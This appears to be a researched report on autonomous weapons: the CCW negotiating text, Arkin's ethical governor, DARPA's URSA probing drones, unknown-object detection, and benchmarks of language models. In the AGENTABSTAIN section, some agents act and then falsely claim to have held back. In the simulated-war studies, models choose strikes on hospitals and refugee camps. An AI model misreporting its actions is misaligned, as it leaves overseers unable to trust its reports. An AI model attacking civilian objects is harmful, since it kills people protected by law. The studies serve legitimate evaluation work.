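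If good monitoring would reveal the defect after 200 flights, the tests save only 64 units and immediate fielding is better. Immediate fielding is also better if the war is so intense that each flight has a one-in-five chance of destroying a launcher, which raises the loss from delay to 200 units. These figures are invented and leave out the time needed for repairs, but they show that the case for fielding quickly depends on watching the weapon closely afterwards. Three of the GAO's ten officials could not confirm that this would happen. Liang reports that the proposed budget for the Pentagon's operational testing office is two-thirds smaller, which is also hard to reconcile with a policy of rapid testing, because fewer testers would have to work faster or check less.

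Some of the resistance came from a supplier, Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". A supplier may know its technology's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but reliability also depends on the task. A model unfit to select people in a city might still be adequate for detecting an active radar at sea.

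### The Geneva text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the CCW, the parent treaty of the 1996 mines protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) does this work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

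The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was the draft before the group at the start of 2026. It calls on states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. Directive 3000.09 does not name a limit on the number of engagements. Such a limit would make little difference to a loitering munition, which can attack only once, but on an armed drone or a swarm it would restrict how often a single fault could kill. Under the draft, a weapon also should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, such as by extending its own time over the road.

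Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. Either is enough, so a weapon could comply with only a radio command or only a timer. This makes the measure workable for weapons that lose contact, but people could not call back a weapon with only a twelve-hour timer if an evacuation began in the second hour. The draft does not define "timely", which would have to mean seconds for a munition in its final dive but could mean much longer for one still crossing uninhabited land.

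Like the American directive, the draft contains no specific duty to hold fire when the weapon cannot identify an object. It relies on the existing law of armed conflict for that duty, and it prohibits using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. The prohibition could cover a weapon that often encounters objects outside its model, depending on how accurately users must predict its effects.

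A July 2026 version was stricter in some respects and looser in others. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praises the version's requirements for human control and for predictable, reliable selection of targets, but regrets that it no longer restricts targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon may identify the bus correctly and still commit a false engagement by attacking it after it has returned to civilian use. Limiting the target types removes that doubt before launch, but it also rules out some lawful targets.

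The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after concessions. Austria's delegate complained the following week that a few delegations had forced late changes and that "important paragraphs" had gone, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that it did not read the references to control and human judgement as requiring constant direct human control. It also held that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. That interpretation is compatible with rules that make a weapon stop itself, since such rules matter most when nobody is directly controlling it.

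In the same transcript, the chair explains that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers themselves have picked out, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses which objects to attack within a broader category still counts as autonomous. The swarm that arrives to find its tanks scattered would seem to count as autonomous if it began searching for any tank in the area to attack.

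Governments considered the report at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Russia had argued in September that existing law covers these weapons and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

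The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a binding protocol in 2028.

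## Two research designs, Arkin's ethical governor and DARPA's URSA

Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva draft both leave open how a weapon's software should hold fire when it cannot identify an object. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on one answer between 2007 and 2009 with support from the U.S. Army Research Office. His "ethical governor" is a program that checks each of a robot's proposed attacks and blocks those that break its rules. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, later tried a different method in its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy programme (URSA). Drones would approach a suspicious person, give a warning and use the person's reaction as evidence.

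### How the governor decides

The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines from running too fast. A robot's main control software may propose an attack, but the weapon fires only if the governor lets the command through. Arkin built a prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan and ran it on a simulated armed drone. Before any attack, commanders must have authorised lethal force, there must be a military need for it, and a person must have accepted responsibility. The software then works through five steps:

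1. The perception software assigns the object to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a degree of certainty. That certainty must exceed a threshold that someone set before the mission.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and orders into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
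4. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule of engagement that requires this attack. If it finds none, it also blocks the attack.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

Arkin's design forbids firing by default. The robot leaves even a lawful target alone unless an order requires it to attack. Prohibitions from the law of war are kept in a permanent store, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement are kept in a second store that commanders change for each mission.

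A blocked attack amounts to abstention, since the robot resumes its mission and reports which rule stopped it. If a known target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot instead alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner, but it must first detect the surrender or the wound. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined case where an AI assistant detects movement around an enemy armoured vehicle and recommends sending a drone for a closer look. The drone finds wounded soldiers. Arkin's team mentions that a robot could use special tactics to become more certain about an unclear object, but the prototype's algorithm has no step for choosing such a tactic.

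### A convoy beside a hospital

In one of the team's test scenarios, the drone finds a small enemy convoy inside an area where it is allowed to attack. There is a hospital close by to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. Its control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies.

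The convoy's position violates no prohibition, and the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" creates an obligation to attack. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, which has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy in the team's hypothetical figures. It rejects release points from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the flats until it finds one that spares both buildings. It then permits the attack, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

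The law of war allows some incidental harm, so this outcome is not necessarily wrong. But the search leaves out two options that might have spared the taxi. It covers weapons and release points at one moment, so it never compares bombing now with waiting a few minutes for the taxi to drive off. It also tries a smaller weapon only if the larger one fails the test, and because the bomb passes, it never reaches the Hellfire missiles. The bomb can kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire endangers them within 20 feet but has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. Firing all four Hellfires would raise that chance to 59 per cent if their results were independent.

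In a second scenario, the same drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as cultural property. The soldiers are safer in the cemetery than the taxi's occupants are on the road only because of the categories the programmers wrote into the rules.

### A wrong label passes every check

Everything after the first step depends on the label the perception software supplies. Arkin's team called it a "major assumption" that such software could identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, disputed this, arguing that robots had no adequate way to tell civilians from fighters and that the law does not define a civilian precisely enough for the definition to be turned into code. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, objects to the rules as well as the inputs, because he thinks applying the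 law of war to a new situation takes human judgement.

Image recognition has improved greatly since Sharkey first made this objection, but a more accurate classifier would still leave a flaw in the design. If the classifier confidently mislabels drilling equipment as a launcher, the governor records "target identified" as true and discards the degree of certainty. The fifth step weighs the target's importance against the harm to bystanders but leaves out the chance that the target was misidentified, so a target that barely passed the threshold is treated the same as a near-certain one.

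The robot may not fire at an object until it has identified it, but missing evidence about the surroundings does not stop an attack. A prohibition blocks an attack only if the evidence contains the fact that the rule names. The unidentified shape beside the truck produces no statement that a person is there, so it triggers no prohibition. At Minab, a prohibition on attacking schools would not have blocked the attack as long as the database listed the building as a military facility. A designer could make missing evidence stop the attack by requiring a positive finding that the surroundings are clear. The robot would then attack less often, and it would still need a way to detect objects its classifier cannot recognize.

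Arkin described the steps in his 2007 report as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). The two scenarios test the governor's logic with targets that the simulated drone has already identified correctly, so they provide no evidence about how often the governor would stop a real mistake.

An operator can also overrule the governor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor, and what such overrides would involve. According to the technology writer Paul Hyman, military lawyers would receive a message to review after an override, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. An override could allow a justified attack that the governor had blocked, but it could also reverse a correct block. Arkin told Hyman that he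 had received little or no feedback on whether the Pentagon meant to use his design. He has since adapted the governor for health care, he told Robohub.

### Whether a robot can afford to wait

Arkin expects that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who hesitates over a figure holding what may be a rifle risks death, while a robot can let the other side fire first and risk only its own destruction. Arkin also expects robots to avoid confirmation bias, which he illustrates with the Vincennes shootdown.

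The engagement threshold from the worked model shows how strong the argument could be. If an innocent person's death and the soldier's own death each count as 100, the soldier should fire once the probability of an attack exceeds 0.5. If only a robot worth 1 is at risk, the threshold rises to 0.99, so a soldier could be justified in shooting at a doubtful figure in a doorway when a robot would not be.

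That changes when the robot is guarding people. If a real attacker would kill a patrol of four, a missed engagement counts as a loss of 400 and the threshold falls to 0.2, however expendable the robot is. The same applies to the Phalanx gun and the Patriot batteries, which protect ships and cities. In the Kabul strike, the strike cell was in Qatar and in no danger from the white Corolla, but it fired rather than wait because it feared for the people at the airport.

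So Arkin's argument works for a munition hunting parked trucks but is weak for a weapon defending a crowd. It is more convincing as a reason to look closer. A robot can approach a person whose status is unclear, or fly ahead of the patrol it protects, without putting another soldier at risk. If the person shoots at the robot, that resolves much of the doubt, and the loss is a machine rather than a soldier.

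### Asking the person

URSA, which was not a weapon, applied this idea to people on city streets. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* gives the aim as identifying hostile forces before American troops come into contact with them, with humans still deciding whether to escalate. The system was meant to assess people's intent, which cameras can't record, so its designers wanted it to act and then measure how people responded.

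Soldiers at checkpoints already work this way. In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, the programme's manager, describes a van approaching at 55 miles per hour. The soldiers have 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or children. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps fire a flare or warning shots, and learn something from how the driver responds to each. In Root's account, driving past one sign does not make the van a target, but eventually the soldiers conclude, "You've failed a number of tests here."

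At that speed the van starts about 370 metres away. A pedestrian would need more than four minutes to cover the same distance, which leaves time for more warnings and for a supervisor to review the responses. URSA's drones could also give the warnings far from any soldier. According to Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), a drone might tell someone to turn north, check whether they did, and repeat this several times. The machines would act on their own while suspicion was low and bring in a human as it rose.

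DARPA published an example, which GCN (2018) recounts:

1. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing a junction towards the base, away from the usual footpaths.
2. A drone delivers a warning by loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building.
3. The system detects someone leaving by a door at the opposite end, confirms that it is the same person and sends a second drone.
4. The person is again heading for a restricted area. The drone sets off a flash-bang, a device that makes a loud noise and a bright flash, at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning.
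5. The person keeps walking in the same direction at the same gait, even when a third drone flies directly in front and shines an eye-safe laser dot on them.
6. The system alerts a human supervisor, with a summary of the warnings, the responses and the person's location.

Each probe is meant to separate two explanations for behavior that looks the same from a distance. Someone who has taken a short cut should turn back when warned, while an attacker has a reason to continue. But some of these responses are poor evidence. A person who runs into a building could be hiding or obeying, since Root suggested to FCW that a drone might advise people to go to the nearest building. An innocent person could also leave by the far door to avoid the drone.

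The third step carries a separate risk, because the system may have mistaken one person for another. In that case, the second person gets a flash-bang and a stern warning without having heard the first message, and their confused reaction goes into the same summary as the first person's attempt to flee.

### When the warning causes the suspicious behaviour

Root acknowledged that people may fail to hear a drone, or be deaf, and that those who stay outside may have a good reason. Root had learned that suspects who become angry under interrogation are often innocent, and expected that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. The probing could amount to "terrorizing the population". If so, the drone would cause the anger or flight that it then recorded as a sign of hostility.

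A series of warnings can mislead even if each one is informative. In an invented example, 10 of the 1,000 people who approach a base by an unusual route are hostile. A hostile person ignores each warning 80 per cent of the time. Most innocent people ignore each warning only 5 per cent of the time, but one innocent person in twenty is too confused or frightened to follow any instruction and keeps walking.

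| Warnings ignored | Hostile people remaining | Innocent people remaining | Share who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One | 8 | 97 | 8% |
| Two | 6.4 | 52 | 11% |
| Three | 5.1 | 50 | 9% |

The first warning clears almost 900 innocent people. After the third, the remaining group is slightly less likely to be hostile than before, because nearly all the innocent people left by then are those who ignore every warning, while a fifth of the hostile ones turn back. Software that treated the three responses as independent would put the probability of hostility at 85 per cent instead of 9.

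Obeying a warning is stronger evidence here that a person is harmless than disobeying one is that a person is hostile. Only about one in 450 of the people who obey the first warning is hostile. Root preferred to describe URSA as a way to let non-combatants leave before they meet a patrol. An enemy who knows the system could obey and try again later, but the patrol would still gain some time.

Repeating a message louder does not help someone who cannot understand it. Root proposed changing the method, for example by putting a laser on the ground to confirm that the person sees it. A designer could go further and count silence as evidence only after the person has shown some sign of noticing. The crews of Vincennes and the Patriot battery could have used a similar rule for aircraft that did not answer. The rule still would not help with people who see the laser but do not know what it means.

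A drone's movements may be just as unclear. The third drone in DARPA's example flies in front of the person, presumably to mean "stop". *Investigation of Communicative Flight Paths for small Unmanned* describes finding movements that untrained people interpret consistently as an open problem, and reports an online test in which 64 people watched videos. Even if people agree on what a movement means when they watch a video in safety, they may react differently to a drone overhead in a war.

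### What URSA produced

The programme took these doubts seriously and appointed lawyers, ethicists and philosophers as advisers before it awarded any contracts. Daniels and Williams (2020), in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, describe part of this work, which they did at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They conclude that, because the law treats unknown people as civilians, a system unsure of someone's status must check with an operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Designers therefore have to leave the operator enough time to review the machine's findings. Daniels and Williams also report a known lack of research on how reliably software recognises certain kinds of human behaviour, the skill URSA depended on most.

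The wording of the report to the operator also matters. Paul Scharre, one of the advisers, told Defense One that he was comfortable with automation that presents facts, but less so with automation that makes judgements. "Ignored three warnings" sounds factual but assumes that the person heard and understood them. "Kept walking after three warnings" lets the operator consider other explanations.

Little has been published about URSA's results. Root said in 2019, "I'm not convinced that it's going to work." Four companies shared $22.6 million in the first phase, according to FCW, and DARPA planned to keep about two of them. Kitware, a subcontractor that supplied the video analysis, says there were three teams and only its own, led by SoarTech, continued. That team planned field tests from 2020 to spring 2022. Neither Kitware nor DARPA gives an error rate in its account of the programme, so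 the selection shows only that DARPA preferred this team to its rivals.

An error rate would have to cover innocent people who frighten easily or do not understand the drone, and a test with briefed volunteers would probably miss them. DARPA has since started another programme, ASIMOV, to develop benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous systems, with adherence to the commander's intent as a key part. A benchmark for adherence to intent would not measure whether a frightened pedestrian had understood a drone.

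The same escalation could control a weapon. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) requested $15 million for 2019 for a project on patrolling cities with autonomous machines, including aircraft with lethal and non-lethal capabilities. The machines were to escalate force according to the level of hostilities and the confidence that a person intended harm. The document does not connect this project with URSA. But if such a machine based its confidence on ignored warnings, as in the example above, it would direct its strongest response at nearly ten innocent people for every hostile one.

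## Tests of whether machines recognise what they do not know

The confidence figure from an ordinary image classifier often stays high when the input is unfamiliar. Arkin's governor, URSA's escalating warnings and the munition's engagement threshold all depend on a confidence figure that falls in such cases.

Such a classifier computes a raw score for each kind of object in its training pictures. A final step called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the classifier was trained on launchers, trucks and cars, and a real launcher gets raw scores of 9, 5 and 4. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives "launcher" 97.6 per cent. A drilling rig that matches none of the three well might score 2, −2 and −3. The gaps between the scores are the same, so "launcher" again gets 97.6 per cent.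 *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) explains that the percentage measures which known label fits best, and that the classifier must divide the full 100 per cent among the known labels even if none fits.

Engineers call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 97 of every 100 objects it labels with 97 per cent confidence are labelled correctly. They can measure and correct calibration only for the kinds of object they have pictures of. A score of 97 per cent can therefore be right for familiar objects but too high overall, as it was in the worked model when there was a 10 per cent chance that the object was of an unknown kind.

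### Adding an "unknown" output

The most popular way to let a classifier output "unknown" is to set a minimum confidence, according to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Engineers set the minimum at the lowest confidence the classifier gives to objects of known kinds, and anything below it counts as unknown. (Chow's rule would derive the minimum from the losses instead, if the probabilities were right.) Zhao and colleagues point out that the method fails when an unknown object resembles a known one.

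Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases in which it accepts a label, and the error among accepted cases is the share of those labels that are wrong. In an invented example, the classifier calls 1,000 objects launchers, of which 800 are launchers, 100 are ordinary trucks and 100 are drilling rigs.

| Minimum confidence | Launchers accepted | Trucks accepted | Rigs accepted | Coverage | Error among accepted |
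|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 640 | 30 | 60 | 73% | 12.3% |
| 95% | 480 | 6 | 45 | 53% | 9.6% |
| 99% | 320 | 1 | 30 | 35% | 8.8% |

With F at 100 and M at 10, attacking the accepted objects is worthwhile only if fewer than 9.1 per cent of them are errors. The munition meets this condition only with a minimum of 99 per cent, and it then passes over 480 real launchers. Its total loss is 7,900 units, compared with 8,000 for never attacking anything. Nearly all the remaining errors are rigs, because raising the minimum removes trucks much faster than rigs.

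Another method measures how far an object lies from the training pictures. The network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. The system flags an object as unknown if the distance from its list to the nearest training example's list exceeds a threshold. The threshold might be set so that 99 per cent of training examples are within that distance of their own nearest neighbour. This method would flag the drilling rig if its list were far from all the launchers' lists. Zhao and colleagues note that distance methods also perform poorly when the lists for unknown objects fall among those for known ones.

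### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one, on average. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on. They score each picture by how badly its true label fits, for example as one minus the probability the classifier gave that label. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For each new object, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A truck that gets 0.55 for "launcher" and 0.40 for "truck" keeps both labels, which is a reason to look again or ask an operator. If "launcher" gets 0.97, the system keeps only that label.

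At least 90 per cent of such sets are guaranteed to contain the true label, whatever the classifier's faults. The guarantee requires the new objects and the 99 pictures to be exchangeable, meaning they behave like draws from one shuffled pile. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, note that it can fail when conditions change. It does not apply, for example, to a munition calibrated in one country in summer and flown over another in winter.

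The method can fail badly on data from a new source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied it to five models that predict chronic kidney disease, aiming for sets of answers that included the right one 90 per cent of the time. Four of the five models met that target on patients from the original data. On patients from a different hospital, the sets included the right answer only 21 to 25 per cent of the time. There were two possible answers, so choosing one at random would have been right about half the time.

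The guarantee is also an average over all objects. If there are 900 trucks and 100 launchers, a system can reach 90 per cent by including the right label for 850 trucks and only 50 launchers. On a road with equal numbers of each, the same system would include the right label 72 per cent of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of labels is enough to break the guarantee, even if the images look the same.

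Engineers can partly repair the method. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that monitors for changed conditions and gives more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new ones. The correction needs accurate estimates of how conditions have changed, and the formal guarantee does not strictly apply because the system takes shortcuts. Siahkali and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy on standard image tests, but their prediction sets grew larger, which for a weapon means more abstentions.

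None of these repairs helps with the drilling rig. Its true label is not among the candidates, so no set can contain it.

### Birds and aircraft

In a May 2026 study, Chen and colleagues measured how often a strong classifier accepts images of things it was not trained on. They used photographs of 200 bird species. The classifier was trained on 100 of them, and the other 100 served as unknowns. It consisted of DINOv2, a powerful general-purpose image model, with a simple final layer added, and it accepted a label only above a minimum confidence. It accepted 16.3 per cent of the unknown birds as known species. Of the unknown birds on which it was at least 90 per cent confident, it accepted 44.2 per cent. It also rejected 23.8 per cent of the birds from species it had learned.

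The system rejected more than half of the unknown birds in that confident group, so its minimum confidence for accepting a label must have been above 90 per cent, and every unknown bird it accepted must have come from the group. About 37 per cent of all the unknown birds (16.3 divided by 44.2) therefore got at least 90 per cent confidence. A system that acted on any label with at least that confidence would have accepted all of them.

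Better image recognition can make a system more likely to accept objects it does not know. Chen and colleagues tested a system on photographs of 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants. When they replaced an older network with DINOv2, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10.1 to 49.5 per cent, but the share of confident unknowns it accepted also rose, from 48.4 to 86.9 per cent.

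The proposed remedy, EGUR-A, takes the classifier's label and checks whether there is enough evidence that the picture belongs to that class. The picture must be close to the training examples of that class and clearly closer to them than to those of any other. Most of its nearest neighbours must carry the same label, and it must be nearer to the average of that class than to any other average. The weakest result counts, so a strong result on one check can't make up for failure on another. A further check measures how much of the picture falls outside the patterns found in the training data as a whole. The designers set the limits using only known birds, since nobody would have examples of the unknowns in advance.

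| Test | Method | Known kinds rejected | All unknowns accepted | Confident unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Minimum confidence, default | 23.8% | 16.3% | 44.2% |
| Birds | Minimum confidence, stricter | 41.1% | 9.7% | 26.1% |
| Birds | EGUR-A | 41.1% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | Minimum confidence, default | 47.5% | 31.1% | 86.9% |
| Aircraft | Minimum confidence, stricter | 69.8% | 11.6% | 32.6% |
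| Aircraft | EGUR-A | 69.8% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

Much of the improvement on birds comes from rejecting more of everything. When Chen and colleagues raised the ordinary minimum until it rejected 41.1 per cent of known birds, as EGUR-A did, it accepted fewer unknowns overall than EGUR-A. EGUR-A was better only on unknowns that the classifier labelled with confidence. On this test, a weapon that fires at whatever the system accepts would do better with the stricter minimum. On aircraft, EGUR-A was better by both measures, but it rejected seven in ten of the aircraft the classifier had learned, which in a weapon would be missed engagements.

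Another score, called energy, might help with the drilling-rig problem because it keeps the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. At the same rejection rate, however, it accepted 33.3 per cent of the confident unknown birds, more than plain confidence did. On a larger test with 500 known kinds of everyday object, EGUR-A still accepted 33.6 per cent of the confident unknowns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EGUR-A cannot separate an unknown from a known class if the network gives both the same features.

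As with Trumbull's school buses, the practical meaning of these rates depends on how common the unknowns are. With equal numbers of known and unknown birds, 18.5 per cent of the labels accepted at the default setting would be wrong. If one bird in ten were unknown, 3.3 per cent of the accepted labels would be wrong.

### Radar images and radio signals

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic shift, where a new kind of object appears, from covariate shift, where a known kind looks different. For a classifier trained on launchers but not on drilling rigs or snow, a drilling rig is an example of semantic shift and a snow-covered launcher is an example of covariate shift. The classifier may still label the snow-covered launcher correctly, so a detector that flags everything unusual will stop some attacks on correctly identified targets.

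In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) at US Navy and Air Force laboratories found this with radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle. They trained 50 copies of one network, differing only in their random starting values, on simulated images with heavy noise added. They examined four of the copies closely, using a distance detector set to flag about 1 per cent of images like those in training.

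On simulated images without the added noise, the four copies labelled 91 to 99 per cent correctly, yet the detector flagged between 48 and 92 per cent as unfamiliar. On 1,345 real radar images it flagged fewer, although the classifiers made more mistakes. The effect of refusing every flagged real image follows from the study's counts:

| Copy of the network | Error on all real images | Coverage after refusing flagged images | Error among accepted |
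|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31.0% | 70% | 23.7% |
| B | 20.1% | 70% | 15.3% |
| C | 18.9% | 84% | 17.2% |
| D | 12.8% | 68% | 8.3% |

The detector helped every copy, but even with the best one it rejected about a third of the images to cut the error rate by about a third. A designer who happened to pick copy A would have had nearly three times the error rate of copy D.

The detector also flagged 82 to 96 per cent of real images taken from a much higher viewing angle. The classifier's accuracy on these images ranged from 26 to 81 per cent, and the copy with the most flags was the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a detector cannot replace a measure of whether the classifier is right. It did flag every photograph of a household object and every image of random noise, but those look nothing like a vehicle on radar. The test did not include an unfamiliar vehicle, which is the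 case that matters most for a munition over a road.

Results with radio signals are more encouraging. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies drones from the signals they exchange with their operators. The system generates artificial unknown signals and retrains its final layer on the ones it misclassifies. With 25 types of drone, it reached 95.12 per cent accuracy when every type was known and 96.08 per cent when it also had to recognise unknown ones. Radio signals may suit the task because each type of drone has its own transmission pattern. However, the method would miss a drone that flies without a radio link.

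### Language models that should have stopped

Armed forces also use language models to sort intelligence and recommend actions. A model in this role receives reports instead of images, and its unknowns are gaps and contradictions in those reports.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 models as agents that could use software tools such as email, files and bank transfers. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task has a single change that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one altered task, for example, the agent is told to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version, but the official register lists 2025. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

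The changes fall into eight scenario types. The averages below cover all 17 models. The munition examples are illustrative and do not come from the benchmark.

| Scenario | What it might be for the munition | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The order does not name a stretch of road | 51% | 69% |
| Ambiguous action | The order is to "deal with" a truck | 39% | 53% |
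| Conflicting constraints | Attack before noon, but wait for a patrol due at one | 33% | 69% |
| High stakes | The launcher is parked on a dam | 36% | 53% |
| Insufficient tools | No sensor on board can see through the tarpaulin | 67% | 97% |
| Tool failure | The camera stops working | 56% | 76% |
| Conflicting evidence | Camera and radar disagree about the object | 28% | 40% |
| Emergent risk | A bus pulls up during the approach | 55% | 74% |

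The agents were best at noticing that they lacked a tool and worst at noticing that their sources disagreed. The overall scores by developer were:

| Developer | Models and scores |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 39.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 59.4%, Sonnet 4.6 53.4%, Haiku 4.5 49.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 52.5%, GPT-5 49.6%, GPT-5.4 48.7%, GPT-OSS-120B 46.2%, GPT-5.2 42.9%, GPT-5.1 40.6%, GPT-4o 33.0% |
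| Others | GLM-5 47.8%, MiniMax M2.5 41.9%, DeepSeek V3.2 41.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.9%, Kimi K2.5 33.4% |

On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should abstain. Models that were better at one were not reliably better at the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than older ones, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at abstaining. Where they should have abstained, models did so about as often on tasks that would change something (58.5 per cent) as on tasks that only required a report (61.8 per cent).

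In scenarios where the problem emerged partway through, 74 per cent of the failures occurred after one of the agent's tools had returned the warning sign. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where they should have abstained, agents acted and then claimed to have held back. If a munition's software did this, a commander might read that it had abstained when it had fired. Agents also lose marks on the benchmark for stopping without explanation, but an unexplained stop matters less in a weapon because the weapon has still held fire.

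### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated crises. In each crisis, one model played six countries for 14 turns and could choose up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on civilian objects, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

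| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian object | Average number of such strikes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

Drinkall counts these strikes as breaches of the principle of distinction. They were a small part of what the models did, since a simulation allowed up to 252 actions. But even one deliberate attack on a hospital is grave, and the average estimated civilian toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

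Half of the 30 options were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the study did not compare the models with human players. The simulation also left out uncertainty about the facts. The list named the hospital as a hospital, so choosing it was not a failure of recognition. The result is evidence about whether these models stop when given the relevant fact, which a weapon also needs to do.

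*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92.0 per cent of the cases where it could have broken it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three large open models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent. Three small models that could run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent, and compressing them to save memory lowered their scores to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. A weapon without a radio link would have to carry its model on board, so the results for small models may be more relevant.

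WARBENCH also varied the information given to the models. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions. Its score fell to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40 per cent was replaced by contradictory reports. When information was missing, the models did not consistently act more cautiously or request more information. They tended to rely on whatever remained, such as a simple count of troops. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

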